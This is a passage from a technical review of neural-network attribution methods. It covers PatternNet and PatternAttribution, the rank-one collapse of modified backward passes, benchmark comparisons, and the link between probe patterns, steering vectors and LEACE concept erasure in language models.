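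PatternNet does not have this problem in the example. Working layer by layer, it combines the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) in equal parts, which gives (1, 0.5), the same pattern as for the whole network. The two agree in linear networks whose hidden neurons are uncorrelated. When the neurons are correlated, PatternNet can be right for every neuron separately and still be wrong for the network, because the same part of the input can belong to several neurons' signals.

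### Why maps stop depending on the output

A larger problem appears in networks with many layers. Sixt and colleagues started from a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. Replacing a network's trained parameters with random ones changes its output, so a faithful explanation should change too. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation fails this test. Sixt and colleagues found that most methods with a modified backward pass also fail it, and looked for a mathematical reason.

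Apart from the methods that add extra ReLUs, these backward passes multiply the relevance vector by one matrix per layer, so their combined effect is a product of matrices. If this product C has rank one, it can be written as C = c γ^T, where c and γ are vectors. For any relevance vector v from the later layers,

C v = c (γ^T v).

The bracket is a single number, so the map always has the shape of c. The class we ask about and the parameters of the later layers can only change the map's scale and sign. Users normally rescale a heatmap before displaying it, so only a change of sign can remain visible. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, the PatternAttribution map kept its shape and switched its sign.

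### What they prove for non-negative rules

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices themselves converge to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The z+ rule produces non-negative matrices, so the theorem applies to deep Taylor decomposition with this rule and to LRP-α1β0, the equivalent version of LRP. It also applies to Excitation Backprop, which uses the same rule, derived from a probabilistic argument.

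The proof tracks the angles between the columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones. These lie inside the cone spanned by the old columns, so the widest angle cannot grow. Sixt and colleagues show that it shrinks to zero unless the limit has one of the excluded forms.

For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other neuron in that layer. If all relevance starts at the first neuron, the distribution after one layer is (0.7, 0.3), and if it starts at the second, it is (0.3, 0.7). The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 0.72. After four layers, the distributions are about (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), and the cosine is 0.999, so the distribution hardly depends on where the relevance started.

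Because the theorem concerns infinitely many layers, Sixt and colleagues tested the finite case by simulating chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even with half of each matrix's entries set to zero. After seven multiplications, its columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's numerical precision.

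The simulation treated each convolution as if it covered only one location. In a real network with only such convolutions, relevance could not spread between locations, and the collapse would happen separately at each one. With overlapping convolutions, relevance does spread across the image, but more slowly than in dense layers.

### PatternNet and power iteration

Patterns can have negative entries, so the theorem does not cover PatternNet. Sixt and colleagues instead argue from the formula for the pattern, C w / (w^T C w), where w is the filter and C is the input covariance matrix. Power iteration finds a matrix's leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, by taking almost any starting vector and repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix and rescaling it. The pattern is the filter after one such step with C, so it tends to lean towards the direction in which the inputs vary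 most.

For example, two neurons might have filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) and receive two uncorrelated inputs with variances 9 and 1. The filters are at right angles, but the patterns, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), are only about 13 degrees apart. Whatever relevance these two neurons have, PatternNet will usually assign most of it to the first input.

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. If the first is much larger than the second, the matrix is close to rank one. In this example, the ratio of the first to the second is 1 for the filters and 9 for the patterns. Sixt and colleagues calculated this ratio for the pattern matrices of VGG-16 and found that it was above 6 for almost all of them.

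The residual criterion causes this collapse, because the multiplication by C that removes the information about y from the residual also makes the patterns of different neurons more similar. For one neuron, the pattern (0.9, 0.1) correctly describes how the inputs vary with its output. Sixt and colleagues even suggest that PatternNet may be right to converge to one direction, if that direction is the signal. But a signal that is nearly the same for every class does little to explain why the network chose one of them.

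The paper has no proof for PatternAttribution, which multiplies patterns and weights element by element, because the known results about singular values of such products were not strong enough. The theorem could apply if all entries of w ⊙ a+ were non-negative, but the entry for a suppressor that also contains some signal can be negative.

Instead, Sixt and colleagues examined how the matrices of neighbouring layers of VGG-16 align. The gap between the first and second singular values was considerably larger for w ⊙ a+ than for the plain weights. Combining neighbouring layers widened the gap further in some places for w ⊙ a+ but narrowed it for the plain weights. This makes the collapse plausible, but they acknowledge that they studied only one set of patterns for one network.

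### Three tests of the collapse

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16, on ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network with connections that skip over layers) and on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes. They used 200 validation images and three tests:

- They explained the correct class and a randomly chosen class for the same image and compared the maps.
- They randomised the network's parameters layer by layer, starting at the top, and compared each new map with the original.
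- They left the network as it was, replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and passed both down through the same rule.

The first two tests measure similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The third measures the cosine between the two relevance vectors at each lower layer, called cosine similarity convergence. A cosine of 1 means that the two random vectors have come to point in the same direction, so they differ at most in scale and sign. Five draws per image gave 1,000 paths.

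In the first test, the collapsing methods produced maps with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods' maps had values between 0.4 and 0.8. One photograph contained both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, and the LRP-α1β0 maps for the two classes were almost indistinguishable. The second test separated the methods into the same two groups. The table summarises the third test.

| Backward rule | Basis for expecting collapse | Median cosine in the lower layers |
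|---|---|---|
| z+ rule (LRP-α1β0) | Theorem | At least 0.99, among the fastest to converge; above 0.999999 on the CIFAR-10 network |
| PatternNet | Power iteration and singular values | At least 0.99, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Observation only | At least 0.99, slower but still exponential |
| LRP-α2β1 | Observation only | At least 0.99 |
| LRP-α5β4 | Simulation | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
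| Guided backpropagation, DeConvNet, RectGrad | A separate mechanism, the extra ReLU | At least 0.99 |
| DeepLIFT without mixing of signs | Theorem | Converges, among the fastest |
| DeepLIFT | None | No convergence |
| z-rule | None, since it equals gradient times input | No convergence |

The numbers after α and β are the weights of positive and negative contributions. LRP-α5β4 gives negative contributions much more weight than LRP-α2β1 does, which slows the collapse but makes the heatmaps noisier. RectGrad is related to guided backpropagation and keeps only the largest gradient values. In RectGrad, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet, an extra ReLU step makes the backward pass nonlinear, so a product of fixed matrices cannot describe it.

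DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and tracks positive and negative contributions separately. It avoids the collapse because its rule for linear layers lets the two influence each other, with negative weights flipping the sign of the contributions that pass through them.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing. The positive and negative contributions then formed two independent chains, each subject to the theorem, and the method collapsed as predicted. Because they changed only this part of the method, the test is the best evidence in the paper that the missing interaction between signs causes the collapse.

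Some developers of LRP had already noticed that their maps barely depended on the class. One remedy is a composite method that uses the z-rule in the dense layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the parameters of VGG-16, the composite method's maps changed. But the dense layers could only make coarse regions of the map stronger or weaker, because the fine detail within each region came from the convolutional layers, where the collapse still occurred. On ResNet-50, the composite method did not prevent the collapse across the whole image.

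### A test with known objects

The collapse seems hard to reconcile with how well some of these maps locate objects. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested ten explanation methods in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and questions such as what colour a certain object is. Each question determines which object matters, so they could measure how much of the relevance fell on that object.

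LRP performed best with the α1β0 rule in every hidden layer, the setting for which Sixt and colleagues had proved the collapse. On simple questions, an average of 85% of its relevance fell on the right object, compared with 71% for integrated gradients, 58% for guided backpropagation and 43% for gradient times input. LRP also ranked first on a second measure, the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lay on the object, with 72%. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same benchmark, so the absolute numbers may be too high, but every method had this advantage.

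They concluded that the collapse might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf later checked this by retraining the same type of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy (the original reached 93.3%). They then compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind and maps for a different question. The maps for "cube" looked the same as those for "sphere", but the maps changed when the question changed.

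The network's design explains the difference. It divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and combines every pair of grid cells with a numerical summary of the question. The parts that process the image and the question are trained together, so the question already matches the relevant cells when they are combined, and those cells have strong activations. The z+ rule favors strong activations, so its map can highlight the right object without using information from the layers that choose the answer.

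Both results can therefore be correct. A map can reliably show which object the question is about without explaining why the network answered "sphere". The benchmark cannot detect this failure, because the right object is the same whichever answer the method is explaining. Sixt and Landgraf point out that retraining only the final layers to give different answers would not change the explanation.

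### Are the randomisation tests fair?

A second reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), is a criticism of the tests themselves. Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, accept that explanations should depend on a model's parameters, but argue that similar maps before and after randomisation do not prove that a method ignores the parameters.

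Their first objection concerns SSIM, which contains the covariance between two maps. They prove that, given fixed means and no negative covariances, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. A method that returned random noise would therefore get an excellent score on the test, which helps explain why noisy gradient maps do so well.

The second is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a faithful map should give that pixel little relevance both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it. The LRP maps retained many features, and areas such as grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant. In ResNet-34, the skip connections carried enough information past a randomised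 layer to keep the class scores before and after randomisation clearly correlated.

They also report that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image much better than gradient methods did, even though they scored worse under randomisation. Ranking methods only by SSIM after randomisation is therefore unwise, and a low SSIM is not evidence that a map is informative.

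These objections are weaker against the other evidence for the collapse. The comparison of two classes and the test with random relevance vectors do not change the network's parameters, and the test with random vectors does not use SSIM. Noise can make different maps look less alike, so it cannot explain why the maps for a cat and a dog are nearly identical. Unresponsive pixels should make the two maps somewhat similar, but they do not explain why the maps also agree on pixels the network does respond to.

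Binder and colleagues also used a composite method to produce the LRP maps in their own VGG-16 experiment. They applied the z-rule in the dense layers and the γ-rule in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01 towards the output. The γ-rule can pass on negative relevance for any finite γ, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply to it.

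## How the chosen rule changes explanations in practice

In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues presented experiments that varied only the signal estimator, keeping the network and the images the same. The network was VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. Several later tests of back-projection rules also used it.

### Two rankings of the same estimators

The first experiment, already described, scored individual neurons by rho on held-out images. An exact regression for every neuron would have taken too long, so Kindermans and colleagues trained the regression weights v by gradient descent, which took about 24 hours per estimator on one GPU.

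The second experiment, a degradation test, evaluated heatmaps for the whole network. The test divided each image into 9-by-9-pixel patches and ranked them by the total attribution inside each patch. It then replaced the patches one at a time with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the network's confidence in its original prediction. A better heatmap should make the confidence fall faster. The test ran for 100 steps, which covers about 16% of a 224-by-224 image.

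| Estimator | Residual in convolutional layers | Residual in dense layers | Place in the degradation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-component patterns | Much less information left than with the filter | Best of the four measured | 1, by a large margin |
| Identity | Not measured | Not measured | 2 |
| Filter direction | Some information removed in the first layer, little in higher ones | Little removed | 3 |
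| Single pattern | About level with two components in all but one layer | Considerable correlation left | 4 |
| Random | Almost nothing removed | Almost nothing removed | 5 |

The single pattern left much less information in the residual than the filter did, but its heatmap did worse than the filter's and the identity's. On Kindermans and colleagues' comparison image, the single pattern also handled colour poorly and gave a dense heatmap, while the two-component patterns gave a crisp one.

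If we know the covariances exactly, both kinds of pattern have a rho of 1, so the gap in the dense layers must have another source, such as small errors in the estimated patterns. Such errors can lower rho sharply when inputs are strongly correlated. In the two-input example, where y has variance 1 and the nuisance has standard deviation 0.1, the pattern (1.1, 0.1) scores only 0.29, although it is close to the true pattern (1, 0).

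So the large margin in the degradation test comes from something that the criterion doesn't measure. The ReLU may explain it, because a heatmap passes relevance only through active neurons, while the single pattern averages over active and inactive cases. In the object detector discussed earlier, that average satisfied the criterion perfectly but attributed the output to the wrong input. Depth could also explain the margin, because rho evaluates one neuron at a time, while a heatmap combines the patterns of sixteen layers.

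The degradation test is biased toward the identity, which is easiest to see in a linear neuron whose inputs have mean zero. Replacing input i with its mean lowers the output by w_i x_i, which is exactly the identity's attribution. Replacing inputs in descending order of this attribution therefore gives the lowest possible output at every step.

If y = 1 and e = −3, the input is (−2, −3). The true attribution is (1, 0), so we remove the first input, and the output rises from 1 to 3. The identity's attribution is (−2, 3), so we remove the second input, the suppressor, and the output falls from 1 to −2. The test therefore gives a better score to the explanation that highlights the suppressor.

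This bias could explain why the identity did better than the single pattern, even if the single pattern had found the true signals. It doesn't explain why the filter also did better than the single pattern. The two-component patterns did better than the identity despite the bias, which makes their result more impressive.

### Stronger competitors on the same network

The identity, the filter and a random order are fairly weak baselines. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) compared PatternAttribution with a wider range of methods on VGG-16, using patterns that Kindermans and colleagues had fitted.

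Schulz and colleagues also changed the degradation test to run in both directions, removing the most relevant tiles first in one run and the least relevant first in the other. They did this because a network's output can collapse after subtle changes that remove nothing meaningful, so a fast fall is weak evidence that a map marks the important regions. With a good map, the output should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves.

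Their other test used the boxes that ImageNet provides around objects. For a box of n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. They restricted this test to 11,849 images whose box covered less than a third of the picture.

| Method | Degradation, 8×8 tiles | Degradation, 14×14 tiles | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
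| Saliency map | 0.326 | 0.362 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

PatternAttribution is in the middle of the table, slightly worse than guided backpropagation and LRP-α1β0 on degradation and slightly better on the boxes. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of the last convolutional layer, beat all three on degradation without any layer-by-layer back-projection. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps of PatternAttribution and LRP-α1β0 hardly depend on the class, so good scores here probably mean only that these maps find the object.

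The information bottleneck is Schulz and colleagues' own method, and it works in the forward direction. It mixes each activation R in one layer with noise of the same mean and variance,

Z = λ R + (1 − λ) ε,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. For each image, an optimiser adjusts the values of λ so that the network still recognises the class while as little information as possible gets through. The heatmap shows how many bits remain at each location. The calculation can only overestimate this amount, so a region with zero bits is certainly unnecessary for the prediction. A suppressor would keep some bits, because replacing it with noise spoils the prediction.

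Schulz and colleagues tuned their method on the degradation score, which gave it an advantage in that test. Its lead on the boxes is stronger evidence, because they did not tune for that test and the next best method in their full comparison, another LRP variant, reached only 0.441.

### Retraining after removal

Images with grey patches are unlike anything in the network's training set. The ROAR (remove and retrain) test avoids this problem by training a new network on the patched images. If accuracy stays high, the removed inputs were not needed.

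Retraining also treats suppressors more sensibly. When the inputs are y + e and e, a model retrained without y + e can't predict y at all. If e is removed instead, the new model's prediction still correlates with y at 0.71, provided y and e have equal variance. The test therefore ranks y + e above e, but it still counts e, the suppressor, as useful.

In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues applied ROAR to brain recordings. They showed 48 faces to 88 young people, 40 of whom had an autism diagnosis. For each participant, they trained a network to recognise the emotion in the face from electrical activity at 30 electrodes. The networks were right 93% of the time for the autistic group and 86% for the other group.

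When Mayor-Torres and colleagues compared methods by removing parts of the input, the best method depended on how much they removed. PatternNet never differed significantly from random removal. They recommended a squared version of SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, mainly because it is the easiest to implement.

The choice of rule had a larger effect on the comparison between autistic and non-autistic participants. With an LRP rule, the two groups' maps differed significantly in several time windows, most strongly for fearful faces in the first half second. With PatternNet, PatternAttribution and both versions of SmoothGrad, there was no significant difference for any emotion. The recordings and trained networks were the same in every case, so the choice of rule determined whether a group difference appeared. Nobody knows the true pattern in these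 data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the difference found with LRP is real.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

With artificial data, we can check the maps against the truth. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* extends the two-input example to images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal is in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor is in the upper left and upper right, so they overlap in the upper left. All pixels also contain correlated noise. The benchmark has 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and the models are linear classifiers. A pixel counts as important if it contains signal.

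The main score is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the highest signal strength, where the signal had a weight of 8% in the mixture, the classifiers were almost perfect, and the covariance pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and FIRM all approached a perfect score of 1. FIRM measures how much the expected output changes with one input. For normally distributed data, it is the covariance pattern with each entry divided by that input's standard deviation.

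Other popular methods did much worse. LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, levelled off at about 0.6, as did methods that shuffle one input and record the loss of accuracy. LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored in between. Some methods, including LRP, gave more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

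In the example maps, PatternNet recovered both signal corners, but PatternAttribution gave little importance to the corner where signal and distractor overlap. PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the filter, and a filter can reduce the distractor's effect by weighting the cleaner corner more heavily.

This is strong evidence that the rule matters when suppressors are present, but the benchmark closely suits the pattern methods because its data follow a linear forward model and it defines importance as statistical association with the class, which the covariance pattern estimates directly. In the two-input formulas of *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, the pattern, FIRM and two other methods that use the data distribution likewise assign the suppressor exactly zero importance.

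The benchmark also revealed a weakness in single-image explanations. The PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for one image closely matched their average maps and hardly resembled the image. This is unavoidable with a linear model, because the estimated signal is a y, the same vector a multiplied by each image's output y. It doesn't lower the benchmark scores, because the important pixels are the same in every image.

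*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) added three harder, non-linear tasks to a linear one. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or simple edge detectors, neither of which uses the classifier. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, PatternNet and PatternAttribution also showed weaknesses on this benchmark.

### A pattern for each input

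That paper, published in 2025, proposes PatternLocal as a remedy. PatternLocal calculates a new pattern for each input x* that we want to explain:

1. Simplify the inputs if there are too many of them, for example by grouping neighbouring pixels into superpixels.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near x*, with LIME or a similar method. Its weights w are a local filter.
3. Apply this filter to the real training data, which gives an output ỹ = w^T x for each training example.
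4. Weight the training examples by how close they are to x*, using a function called a kernel.
5. Regress each input on ỹ with these weights. The slopes form the local pattern.

With a squared penalty of strength λ on the pattern, the result is

a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var[ỹ] + λ),

where the covariance and the variance use the kernel weights. With λ = 0 this is the covariance pattern for a neighbourhood. The regression uses ỹ instead of the true label because the aim is to explain the model. The true label would give the same slopes for any classifier trained on these data.

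In the earlier example with inputs (s_1 + d, s_2 − d, d) and label sign(s_1 s_2), the local filter at s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 2 is proportional to w = (2, 1, −1). If s_1, s_2 and d all have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the inputs is

C = [2, −1, 1; −1, 2, −1; 1, −1, 1],

with semicolons between the rows. Multiplying gives C w = (2, 1, 0) and w^T C w = 5, so the pattern is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The suppressor's entry is zero because the local filter already cancels d:

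ỹ = 2(s_1 + d) + (s_2 − d) − d = 2 s_1 + s_2.

The same happens at every point, because the gradient always satisfies w_1 − w_2 + w_3 = 0.

This derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set, although step 4 weights the examples by distance. The paper presents the zero as valid for any kernel that depends only on distance, but it is exact only for a very wide one. A narrow kernel selects a small, nearly round cloud of points around x*, in which the inputs are almost uncorrelated and vary equally. The pattern then turns back into the filter direction. For a Gaussian kernel, the formula gives these values:

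| Standard deviation of the kernel | Local pattern |
|---|---|
| Very large | (0.40, 0.20, 0) |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.23, −0.06) |
| Very small | (0.33, 0.17, −0.17) |

The kernel's width is therefore another choice of metric. A wide kernel removes the suppressor but may mix regions where the inputs relate differently to the output. A narrow kernel keeps those regions separate but brings the suppressor back.

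The test of PatternLocal used 40,000 XAI-TRIS images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which the classes depend on T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In the linear task, each class has one shape in a fixed place. In the XOR task, both shapes are present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. In the RIGID task, the shapes move and rotate. The background noise is either independent between pixels (WHITE) or smoothed, so that neighbouring pixels share it and can act as suppressors (CORR).

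PatternLocal did significantly better than all the other methods on the XOR task and on RIGID with independent noise. In a separate test on small XOR images, raising the proportion of correlated noise made every other method worse, while PatternLocal remained stable. We would expect this if its advantage comes from removing suppressors.

RIGID CORR was the exception. PatternLocal still beat the other explanation methods there, but two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, matched or beat it. The blocks have sharp outlines and the smoothed background has none, so an edge filter can find the blocks without using the classifier.

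The comparison is also more favourable to PatternLocal than a real application would be, because its settings were tuned using the true answer, which someone explaining a real classifier does not have. For each task, an automatic search made 200 attempts to find the settings that brought the maps closest to the true answer on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, including the kernel width, while the two edge filters, saliency maps, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none.

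### Artificial brain lesions

The second benchmark inserts three to five artificial lesions into slices of real brain scans. A network has to tell whether the lesions have compact or irregular shapes. For PatternLocal and LIME, the pixels are grouped into superpixels.

The scores are errors, so lower is better. Transport distance is how far the map's importance would have to move to match the lesions, relative to the image size. Outside share is the fraction of importance outside the lesions. The last two columns include only importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

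| Method | Distance, full map | Outside share, full map | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside share, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Saliency map | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

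On the full maps, PatternLocal did slightly better than LIME but worse than every other method, including the edge filters. The paper attributes this to the many superpixels with moderate importance, which readers would normally ignore, and considers the threshold more realistic. Above the threshold, PatternLocal had the lowest distance and highlighted 2.5 superpixels per slice, compared with 4.5 for LIME. But 83% of its importance still lay outside the lesions. Integrated gradients had a smaller share outside them, though its results varied greatly between slices.

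These numbers support the claim that converting LIME's filter into a pattern improves LIME. The comparison with LIME is the only one that changes the back-projection while keeping the surrogate and the superpixels the same. The numbers don't support the paper's broader claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

PatternLocal also needs aligned training images. It regresses each pixel or superpixel on ỹ across many images, which makes sense if the same location shows the same part of the brain in each. In ordinary photographs, a dog may be on the left in one image and on the right in the next, so the covariance at each location mixes dog and background. The PatternLocal paper states this limitation.

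### Words and attention

A word can appear anywhere in a text, so a fixed pattern over positions would make little sense. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* instead fits patterns to the filters of a small convolutional network, which apply the same weights at every position. The network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.875. PatternAttribution highlighted pairs of words with clear sentiment and mostly ignored stop words. The highlights came in pairs because each filter covers two neighbouring words. The evaluation of these maps was only visual and included no comparison with another rule, so the paper shows that the method runs on text, but not that patterns improve the explanation.

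Transformers, the networks behind current language models, include operations that none of the rules for linear neurons cover. They represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, and their attention layers take weighted averages of these vectors. To get the weights, the network computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between the scores.

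Suppose two tokens have the values 4 and 0, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3. If we treat the weights as constants, the layer is linear, and gradient times input gives the first token 3 and the second 0. These shares add up to the output, but the explanation omits how the network computed the weights. The second token gets no share, although raising its score would increase its weight and lower the output.

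If we also apply gradient times input to the scores, we get additional shares. These weights require the first score to exceed the second by 1.10. With scores of 1.10 and 0, the additional shares are 0.82 and 0, so the total is 3.82 although the output is 3. With scores of 11.10 and 10, the weights and the output are the same, but the additional shares are 8.32 and −7.50. As with the uncentred identity, adding the same constant to both scores leaves the output unchanged but can change the attribution by any amount.

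Normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size, create a similar choice. If the vector (3, 4) is divided by its length, 5, the first entry becomes 0.6. Gradient times input attributes 0.384 of this output to the first input entry and −0.384 to the second. These attributions always sum to zero, because multiplying the whole vector by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. If we treat the length as a constant, the attributions are 0.6 and 0.

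Conservation is therefore a reason to treat the attention weights and the length as constants. But as in a single neuron, it doesn't determine the rule, because we could assign half of the attention layer's output to the values and half to the scores, and the shares would still add up to 3.

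## The same choice for concept directions in language models

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a vector of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers look for directions in the space of hidden states that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or French. To detect a concept, they train a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weight vector w to compute a score w^T h from a hidden state h. The score indicates whether the concept is present. Researchers also use steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs so that the output expresses the concept more strongly.

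The probe's weight vector is a filter, so we can use it to read the concept, but it doesn't determine which vector to add to steer the model. People often add the weight vector anyway. For example, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to separate pairs of emotions in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, scales each probe's weight vector to length 1 and uses it as a steering vector.

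Suppose the hidden state is h = (z + e, e), where z is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and e is an unrelated property, such as the text's formality. The filter is again (1, −1) and the valid patterns are (1 + t, t). Adding any of them raises the probe's score by 1 but also changes e by t. From the state (3, 3), which has z = 0 and e = 3, the true pattern (1, 0) leads to (4, 3), the state of an equally formal text with the concept. The rescaled filter (0.5, −0.5) leads to (3.5, 2.5), which has the concept but a formality of 2.5. The probe returns 1 for both states, so it can't detect the change in formality.

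### The pattern of a two-class probe

With a two-class label, the pattern is easy to find. Let π be the share of examples with the concept, and let Δμ be the mean hidden state with the concept minus the mean without it. Then

cov[h, z] = π(1 − π) Δμ and var(z) = π(1 − π),

so regressing the hidden state on the label gives exactly Δμ. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use this result to replace probe weights with mean differences.

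The pattern of a least-squares probe's own output has the same direction, because C w = cov[h, z], as we saw earlier. The variance of that output is R² π(1 − π), where R² is the share of the label's variance that the probe explains. Dividing gives

a = C w / (w^T C w) = Δμ / R².

A weaker probe has a longer pattern because its scores differ less between the classes, so raising the score by 1 takes a larger step.

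The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, as in the two-channel example, but the result is not exact for logistic regression, which most probes use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights, pattern and mean difference for 150 probes, across 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both models, but the median between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 (about 73 degrees) in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 (about 77 degrees) in Qwen 2.5 7B.

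The 0.99 is partly expected, because the pattern depends on the covariance between the hidden states and the probe's output, and this output follows the labels on the training states if the probe fits well. The small cosines are more informative, because nothing forces the weights to lie so far from the pattern. The weights were also less stable than the pattern. Each probe was trained five times, on overlapping parts of the data. Between the two least similar versions, the median cosine was 0.82 or 0.84 for the weights, depending on the model, and 0.99 for the pattern.

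### Erasing a concept leaves the residual

LEACE, the concept-erasure method behind the earlier covariance theorem, makes a concept linearly unpredictable while changing the vectors as little as possible. For centred data x and a concept Z, its formula is

r(x) = x − W^+ P W x.

Here W is the whitening matrix C^-1/2, which makes all directions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and W^+ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes the whitening. P is the perpendicular projection onto the whitened covariance between x and Z.

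*LEACE* is mainly about class labels, but it allows continuous concepts if we measure prediction by squared error. We can therefore ask what happens when the concept is a neuron's own output, y = w^T x. The following derivation is not in the paper, but needs only its formula and an invertible C:

1. The covariance between x and y is C w.
2. Whitening turns it into u = C^-1/2 C w = C^1/2 w.
3. The projection onto u is P = u u^T / (u^T u), and u^T u = w^T C w.
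4. Undoing the whitening gives W^+ P W = C^1/2 u u^T C^-1/2 / (w^T C w) = C w w^T / (w^T C w).

The result is

r(x) = x − C w w^T x / (w^T C w) = x − a y,

which is exactly the residual of the linear pattern estimator. Erasing a neuron's output from its input and subtracting the estimated signal are the same operation.

The change that LEACE makes is the estimated signal, and the paper proves that it has the smallest mean square of any change made by a linear map that removes the covariance, whichever inner product we use to measure length. The pattern depended on the choice of metric when we imposed only the output constraint, but once we also require an uncorrelated residual, every metric gives the same estimator.

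For a two-class label, LEACE applies the least-squares probe (the filter) to each state and subtracts along Δμ (the pattern). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction in this case. Many older methods used a perpendicular projection, which uses the same direction for both steps. The table compares the options for x = (y + e, e), where y and e are independent with variance 1.

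| What we remove | What is left | Mean squared change | Share of y's variance still predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything along the filter (1, −1) | (e + y/2, e + y/2) | 0.5 | 20% |
| Everything along the pattern (1, 0) | (0, e) | 2 | 0% |
| The estimated signal (LEACE) | (e, e) | 1 | 0% |

Removing the filter direction stops the original probe from predicting y, but a new probe can still predict it. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, therefore repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. When the LEACE paper tested erasing parts of speech from the language model BERT, this method removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17. After those 20 rounds, a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common class.

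Removing everything along the pattern erases y but also removes some of e. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions, has this problem. In LLaMA 7B, erasing parts of speech at every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Someone using only SAL would overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

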